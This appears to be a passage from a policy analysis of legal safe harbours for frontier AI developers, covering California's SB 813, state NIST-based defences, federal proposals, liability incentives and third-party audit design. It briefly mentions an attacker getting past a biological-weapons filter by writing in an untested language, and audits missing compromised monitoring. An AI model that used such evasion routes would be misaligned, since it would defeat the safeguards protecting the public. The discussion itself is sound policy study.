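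For example, suppose in 2028 a developer hires an IVO to attack its biological-weapons filter for a month, and the IVO finds no reliable way past it. An attacker later gets past the filter by writing in a language the IVO never tested. The developer can show the jury the IVO's report, and the victims can reply that the tests were too narrow. The victims still have to prove carelessness, as they would have before SB 813.

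The clause may not cover the IVO's report. The law defines a "covered AI audit" as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Anthropic, which supported the bill, distinguished such audits from the work of IVOs, which it said could "technically assess advanced AI models themselves". A month of attacks on a filter seems to be a technical assessment rather than a check of internal controls, so a court might decide that it is not an "audit".

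The Business Software Alliance, the only opponent recorded in the final analysis, objected that the term "identified standards" was undefined and that voluntary audits could become expected. The law partly guards against the second risk by providing that nobody is liable "solely" for failing to comply with a standard. But a claimant could still cite the lack of an audit alongside other evidence of carelessness.

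### Frameworks from NIST in Colorado and Texas

Colorado and Texas tied legal protection to risk-management frameworks such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI risks and identify, measure and respond to them. The framework leaves the safeguards and the acceptable level of risk to the organisation. A company could therefore follow it with an excellent biological-weapons filter or, if it judged the danger to be low, with no filter.

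Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, was mainly about discrimination by systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. It gave companies a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if they carried out their duties under the law. It also gave a company an affirmative defence if it found and fixed a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. This could be NIST's framework, another whose standards were substantially equivalent to the law's requirements or stricter, or one that the Attorney General designated.

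This protection never took effect. Legislators postponed the law and then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, a narrower measure that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on notices, explanations and human review for people affected by automated decisions. It drops the general duty to manage risks, along with the defence based on NIST's framework.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, keeps a similar defence. A company avoids liability under the act if it finds its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. It also avoids liability if it finds the violation through adversarial testing or outside feedback. "Substantially complies" is as open to dispute as the "reasonably conforms" test in Ohio's cybersecurity law.

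The Texas defence has limited relevance to frontier safety. Most of the act's prohibitions apply to people who intend a forbidden result, such as encouraging someone to commit a crime, so a developer whose filter failed through carelessness would probably not have broken the act. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and the defence does not stop injured people from bringing an ordinary negligence claim. Colorado's defence did not stop such claims either.

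### Equivalent federal rules under SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, contains a small provision that works much more like a list of accepted methods. It lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as another way to comply with the act's incident-reporting rules. Those rules require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

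The federal document's reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. It does not have to require a report to California. Once a developer declares to the office that it intends to use the document, California treats it as complying with the state reporting duty for as long as it meets the federal standards. A developer that breaks those standards also violates SB 53, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The office can withdraw the designation if the document no longer meets the conditions.

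This conclusively establishes compliance only with the duty to report, and it gives no protection against a lawsuit over the incident itself. The provision also has little to apply to so far, because Congress has not enacted a general incident-reporting duty for frontier developers.

### Immunity in return for publication

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect developers when doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use AI in their work and a client is harmed. The professional would remain responsible for checking the system's advice.

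To qualify for the immunity, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes a model's training, tests and limits, and a model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. It would also have to give professionals clear information about known failures and suitable uses. It could omit trade secrets from the public documents only if they were unrelated to safety and it explained the omission. It would have to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

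For claims within its scope, this protection is close to conclusive, but nobody would vet the developer's methods beforehand. A developer could qualify by accurately disclosing in a model card that its medical model often misses a rare disease. This makes some sense when a trained doctor can act on the warning, but much less for a biological attack, whose victims would never see the model card and would have no chance to protect themselves.

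Illinois legislators considered a 2026 bill, SB 3444, under which a frontier AI developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to result either from someone using a frontier model to create a weapon of mass destruction or from a model doing something on its own that would be a crime if a person did it. OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it.

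The Illinois bill protected developers only from liability for the largest harms, whereas Ball's threshold would have limited protection to smaller ones. Under the bill, victims could sue a careless developer whose model enabled an attack that injured 20 people and caused little property damage, but victims' families could not sue if the same carelessness led to 200 deaths.

Under the bill, a developer would also count as having met the publication requirements if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements or made a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. The amount of work could differ greatly depending on which outside rules the developer chose, but the immunity was the same.

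SB 3444 does not appear to have become law. Illinois did enact a different frontier AI law in 2026, which requires large developers to undergo independent compliance audits every year, according to the California analysis on CalMatters. California has only created a voluntary system for approving auditors.

### Federal proposals after the November elections

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, which limits what a state safe harbour can do. Even the March 2025 version of SB 813 might not have protected a Californian developer if someone injured in Nevada sued under Nevada law. Congress could bar such claims nationwide, as it did for many claims over fully approved medical devices. Ball preferred a federal version of his proposal partly for this reason.

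The FRONTIER Act has brought IVOs into the federal debate. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis of SB 813 also mentions an unnamed federal discussion draft that would create a national centre to license IVOs. Licensing an assessor does not by itself change a developer's liability. Congress would have to add a separate clause to do that, and SB 813 shows that such a clause can range from a near-complete defence to one that only restates that an IVO's assessment can be used as evidence.

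In June 2026, Anthropic published a draft framework for legislation that would make independent evaluation compulsory within six months of enactment. The evaluator, which could not have a financial interest in the developer, would see the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. The government would publish standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system, and provide or arrange funding so that evaluators did not depend on a single client.

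In an accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. The evaluation provisions make assessment a condition of doing business and offer no protection from lawsuits in return, whereas under Ball's proposal and the early versions of SB 813, developers would have chosen to be assessed in order to gain legal protection.

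Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's framework appears to have become law by early December, and the RISE Act has not passed either. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress and find new votes in both chambers. The November elections also affect SB 813, because Newsom could not run again and the Government Operations Agency will write most or all of its criteria for IVOs under his successor, who takes office in January.

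### Assessors, documents and methods

The proposals differ both in what they do to liability and in what a government checks before it grants the benefit.

| Measure | What the government vets | Effect of compliance | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Private regulators | Conclusive protection from tort claims over other people's misuse | Not enacted |
| SB 813 as signed | Assessors | Evidence that a court may weigh | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
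| Colorado's 2024 law | Any extra frameworks that the Attorney General designates | Presumption and affirmative defence, against the state only | Replaced before it took effect |
| Texas's AI act | Nothing in advance | Defence for self-discovered violations, against the state only | In force |
| SB 53's reporting rule | Equivalent federal reporting rules | Conclusive compliance with the reporting duty only | In force |
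| RISE Act | Nothing in advance | Near-conclusive immunity when professionals use AI | Pending in Congress |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nothing in advance | Immunity for critical harms, except intentional or reckless ones | Apparently not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Assessors | None from a licence alone | Not enacted |
| Anthropic's framework | Evaluators | None | A proposal |

None of these measures would have officials test a safeguard such as the filter and list it as an accepted method that other developers could copy. Approving assessors is easier than approving safeguards, because a state can check an organisation's staff, finances and independence without knowing how to stop a jailbreak. An assessor can also change its tests as attacks change, without waiting for a rulemaking. But two competent IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same filter, and a developer would not know in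 advance which tests a court would find convincing.

SB 53's reporting rule is the exception because officials check one specific way of complying against a stated standard and can later withdraw their approval. The rule covers a procedure whose results officials can read on a form, and they do not have to judge whether a model is safe.

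## Does protection from liability weaken the incentive to do more?

Legal protection gives a developer a reason to adopt a listed method, but it can also remove the reason to do anything more. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the harm the developer would otherwise expect to pay for, and on whether the list includes every precaution worth taking. It also depends on the certifier, whose review of whether the developer used the method properly partly replaces a court's scrutiny.

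### A developer with two precautions

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with no safeguards would cause $100 million in expected harm, which is the sum of each possible accident's cost multiplied by its probability. The listed filter costs $10 million. A further precaution, a team that reviews suspicious conversations, costs another $12 million.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
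|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Filter | $10 million | $40 million | $50 million |
| Filter and review team | $22 million | $10 million | $32 million |

A developer that has to pay for all the harm bears the same total costs as society, so it uses both the filter and the review team. If using the filter protects it from all liability, the developer pays only for its precautions. The review team would then cost it $12 million and save it nothing, so it uses only the filter, and society loses $18 million.

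A rebuttable presumption falls between these cases. Let *q* be the probability that a claimant overturns it. The developer expects to pay 40*q* in damages with the filter alone and 10*q* with both precautions, so the review team is worth its cost when

30*q* > 12, or *q* > 0.4

If claimants overturn the presumption only one time in four, the developer will not hire the team.

This calculation assumes that *q* is the same whatever the developer does. If courts overturn the presumption because a developer skipped an affordable precaution, hiring the team also makes a successful claim less likely. If hiring the team reduced that chance to zero, the developer would save 40*q*, and *q* would only have to exceed 0.3. A rebuttal based on what a careful developer would have done therefore creates a stronger incentive than one based only on what the developer knew.

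Even without a safe harbour, developers rarely expect to pay for all the harm they cause. For example, victims may be unable to prove which model helped an attacker. The same arithmetic shows how protection changes the behaviour of developers who expect to pay for different shares of the harm.

| Share of the harm the developer expects to pay | Precautions without protection | Precautions if the filter gives full protection | Change in society's total cost |
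|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | None | None | None |
| 10% to 17% | None | Filter | Falls by $50 million |
| 17% to 40% | Filter | Filter | None |
| Over 40% | Filter and review team | Filter | Rises by $18 million |

Different costs would move these boundaries, but a safe harbour will tend to improve the conduct of developers with little to fear from lawsuits and worsen that of developers with a lot to fear. In the third row, its only effect is that victims lose compensation.

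### Unpredictable courts and unpayable damages

Developers also cannot be sure what a court will consider careful enough. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that this uncertainty can lead companies to take either too much care or too little. It weakens a company's incentive to take care because a careless company may escape liability, but it also strengthens that incentive because extra care makes the company less likely to be found liable.

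Suppose a third precaution costs $5 million and reduces expected harm from $10 million to $8 million, so it costs society more than it saves. But if it also reduces the chance that a jury finds the developer careless from 60% to 5%, the developer's expected damages fall from $6 million to $0.4 million, so the developer buys it. More erratic juries can have the opposite effect. If they find against a developer 30% of the time when it uses only the filter and 10% of the time when it also has a review team, the team saves the developer $11 million in expected damages. That is slightly less than the team costs, so the developer doesn't hire it.

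A safe harbour would prevent the first error by defining when the developer has done enough, but it would prevent the second only if the list of accepted methods included the review team.

A developer also cannot pay more than it has. The expected harm of $40 million might come from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $40 billion disaster. A developer with $10 billion could pay only a quarter of the damages, which puts it in the third row of the table. Even if the law made it fully liable, it would use the filter but not hire the team. It would need at least $16 billion in assets or insurance before the threat of a lawsuit gave it a reason to do more. For the worst harms, then, liability alone provides less safety than critics of immunity expect, so immunity may also remove less of an incentive.

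### The case for protection

A certifier can require a precaution before anyone is hurt, whereas courts act afterwards. This is the best argument for Dean Ball's proposal, which offers developers immunity to encourage them to accept voluntary oversight.

The model supports him if the certifier's standard includes every precaution worth taking. A safe harbour need not weaken precautions in that case. Suppose a developer must have both the filter and the review team to gain full protection. Certification then costs $22 million and eliminates its damages, which is cheaper than using the filter alone for any developer that expects to pay more than 30% of the harm. Developers that expect to pay between 30% and 40% would therefore hire the team because of the safe harbour, and those that expect to pay more than 40% would do no less than before.

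A certifier can only require precautions it knows about. A fully liable developer has a reason to look for better ones, but a developer protected from liability gains nothing in court by finding them. This matters a great deal for AI safeguards because developers have improved them substantially from one year to the next.

Competition between certifiers might strengthen the incentive to improve safety methods. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. A regulator that found a cheaper way to reach the required level of safety would attract more customers, so regulators would have a reason to invest in better methods. They could also hire experts whom governments struggle to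 afford.

A market of competing regulators needs a government that can tell when a regulator is failing. Otherwise the regulators may compete by being lenient. Failure is hard to detect when the regulators are meant to prevent harms as rare as biological attacks.

Hadfield and Clark's argument also does not depend on immunity. The law would require developers to take part, so it would not have to reward them for doing so.

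### The case against

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal legislation from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, combines compulsory oversight with full liability. It would apply to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. These developers would have to meet federal minimum standards and submit to examinations, but passing would never give them immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability.

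Federal compliance would still have one legal benefit, because it would also satisfy any state requirement that covered the same conduct and was no more protective than the federal one. This would spare the developer duplicate regulation without affecting the claims of people it injures.

ARI wants the minimum standards to rise over time. A developer that demonstrates a stronger safeguard can prompt the government to require more of everyone in the next cycle. This could discourage developers from revealing improvements, because a safeguard they had paid for voluntarily would become a permanent requirement. A market leader might not mind, since its rivals would have to catch up. Liability gives developers a separate reason to adopt the safeguard, whatever they expect the regulator to do.

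The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. This would make developers strictly liable, so they would have to pay for the resulting harm even if they had been careful. A developer usually knows more about its model than a regulator or jury does, and strict liability lets the developer decide which precautions are worthwhile without anyone having to list them.

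Some disasters could cause more damage than anyone could pay for, so Weil would make developers pay for the risk earlier. He would allow punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something much worse. For example, if an AI agent caused $1 million of damage through a failure that had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion, a court could add up to $100 million for the risk of the larger disaster. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

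These remedies face practical obstacles. US courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that insurers will be more useful for everyday risks of deploying AI than for the "fundamentally uncertain risks" of developing frontier models.

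Much of the disagreement with Ball depends on whether legislators can make oversight compulsory. If they can, immunity rewards developers for something they would have to do anyway, but otherwise it may be the only inducement strong enough to persuade a reluctant developer to let an outsider examine its practices.

### Four ways to limit the protection

A legislature could cap how much a developer has to pay in any one case, which would affect incentives in the same way as limited assets. For the $40 billion disaster, a cap below $16 billion would remove the reason to hire the review team. But a cap lets insurers plan for a known maximum. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, for example, limits the liability of nuclear operators but requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident.

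Another option is to exclude recklessness, as Ball does. A developer would lose its protection if it knew of a working attack on its filter and consciously ignored the danger. But a developer that saved $12 million by not hiring a review team would probably be careless at most, so the exclusion would seldom affect that decision. It could even reward ignorance, because a developer that never looks for attacks would not know about them and could keep its protection. The exclusion works better if the safe harbour also requires regular testing.

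Protection could also weaken as the harm grows, as in Ball's alternative version with a $500 million threshold. Suppose that, with the filter alone, disasters above the threshold account for $30 million of the expected harm and smaller accidents for $10 million, and that the review team would reduce each figure to $5 million. A developer liable only above the threshold would save $25 million by hiring the team, so it would still hire it. Under the Illinois bill, which protected developers only from the largest harms, it would save only $5 million and would not hire the team. The threshold would also fail to preserve the incentive if the developer could pay only a quarter of the damages from a disaster, because its saving would then drop to about $6 million.

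Finally, a developer could lose its protection if it conceals a failure. Suppose it discovers a way past its filter, and reporting the flaw would cost $5 million in repairs and lost business. If it stays silent, it risks losing its protection against $40 million of expected harm, so silence is more expensive if the chance of discovery is above one in eight. This condition is the easiest of the four to justify because it places little burden on an honest developer, provided that developers that report a flaw keep their protection while they repair it.

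*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many authors include both Ball and Weil, is cautious about liability shields. It describes the case for them as strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model and even best practice could not plausibly have prevented the misuse. In such a case, there is no further precaution for the shield to discourage. But someone would have to decide whether the developer could have done more, and a list is supposed to avoid that kind of dispute.

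### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

All these arrangements rely on someone to check the developer honestly. New Zealand's private building certifiers depended on builders for their fees, and SB 813 lets assessors charge the developers they assess. The best evidence on whether such fees make checks less honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly reports from outside auditors, who measure their emissions. The rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, well below the estimated cost of taking all the required measurements at most plants, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

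Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, of which they randomly assigned about half to the new rules:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, chosen at random, on unannounced visits.
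- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. According to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. They reported that nearly three-quarters of plants were just below the limit, when only 19% were. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change.

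The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cleaned up their wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants with small violations therefore had little to fear from an honest report. For AI, this suggests that better audits will change a developer's conduct only if a bad result has serious consequences, such as losing its legal protection.

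The researchers tested all the changes as one package, so they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own. Two years is too short to show whether auditors would eventually collude with the engineers who checked them. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted it in January 2015.

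### Paying for AI audits

Central payment would be easy to adopt for AI. Under ARI's blueprint, developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. Government staff would do all the examinations at first. If enough qualified private assessors emerged, each developer would have two assessors for each type of risk, one that it chose and one that the government assigned. A marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. The government would still do some examinations itself, and these would serve much the same purpose as Gujarat's repeat readings.

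*Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for auditors to depend less on the companies they audit. It suggests investigating whether insurers, an industry levy or a pool run by a regulator could fund audits, but does not recommend one over the others because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment.

AI differs from pollution in two ways that make the reform harder to copy. First, the market is smaller. Rules for financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An assessor that worked only for five frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would get 20% of its fees from each one.

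A repeat test is also less informative for AI safeguards than for chimney emissions. When a second engineer measures the same chimney, the result shows fairly directly whether the first reading was honest. A second team can rerun an attack on an AI system's filter and confirm the first team's score, but both may have missed the attack that matters. Repeat tests would therefore catch lazy or dishonest assessors more reliably than they would catch inadequate tests.

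### What an audit can detect

How much protection an audit justifies also depends on how thorough the audit is. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an outsider can place in the findings. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
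| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Careless safety work and selective reporting of test results | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in systems they did not sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
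| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 the paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. According to the paper, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

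Broad immunity in return for an AAL-1 audit would be a very good bargain for the developer. If a $600,000 audit protected it from a possible $500 million claim, the audit would pay for itself at a 0.12% chance of that claim, even if it made the model no safer. The paper warns against giving companies broad immunity in return for shallow audits.

The rule that developers lose their protection for concealing failures also has a weakness, because audits at the first two levels are not designed to detect concealment. Until AAL-3 is practical, the rule would depend largely on employees willing to report their employer. ARI's blueprint would protect such employees by law and let their reports trigger an examination.

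Even an honest, competent audit may cover too little. An auditor might examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier model that only its staff use. The company might also relax the audited model's filter or give it a new tool the week after the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that certificates specify the model version and safety settings they cover, and that they lapse or be downgraded after a material change. Legal protection could have the same limits, so that an audit of a public chatbot would not protect the developer if an unexamined internal agent caused the harm.

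Auditors may want protection of their own, because one lawsuit could cost them far more than they earned from the audit. Without protection, they might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. ARI would relax auditors' liability while government examiners are checking the same things, then restore it once the public depends mainly on the private auditors. If a legislature instead shielded both the developer and its auditor from liability for the same failure, the victims would have nobody to sue, and neither company would have a financial reason to look harder for problems.
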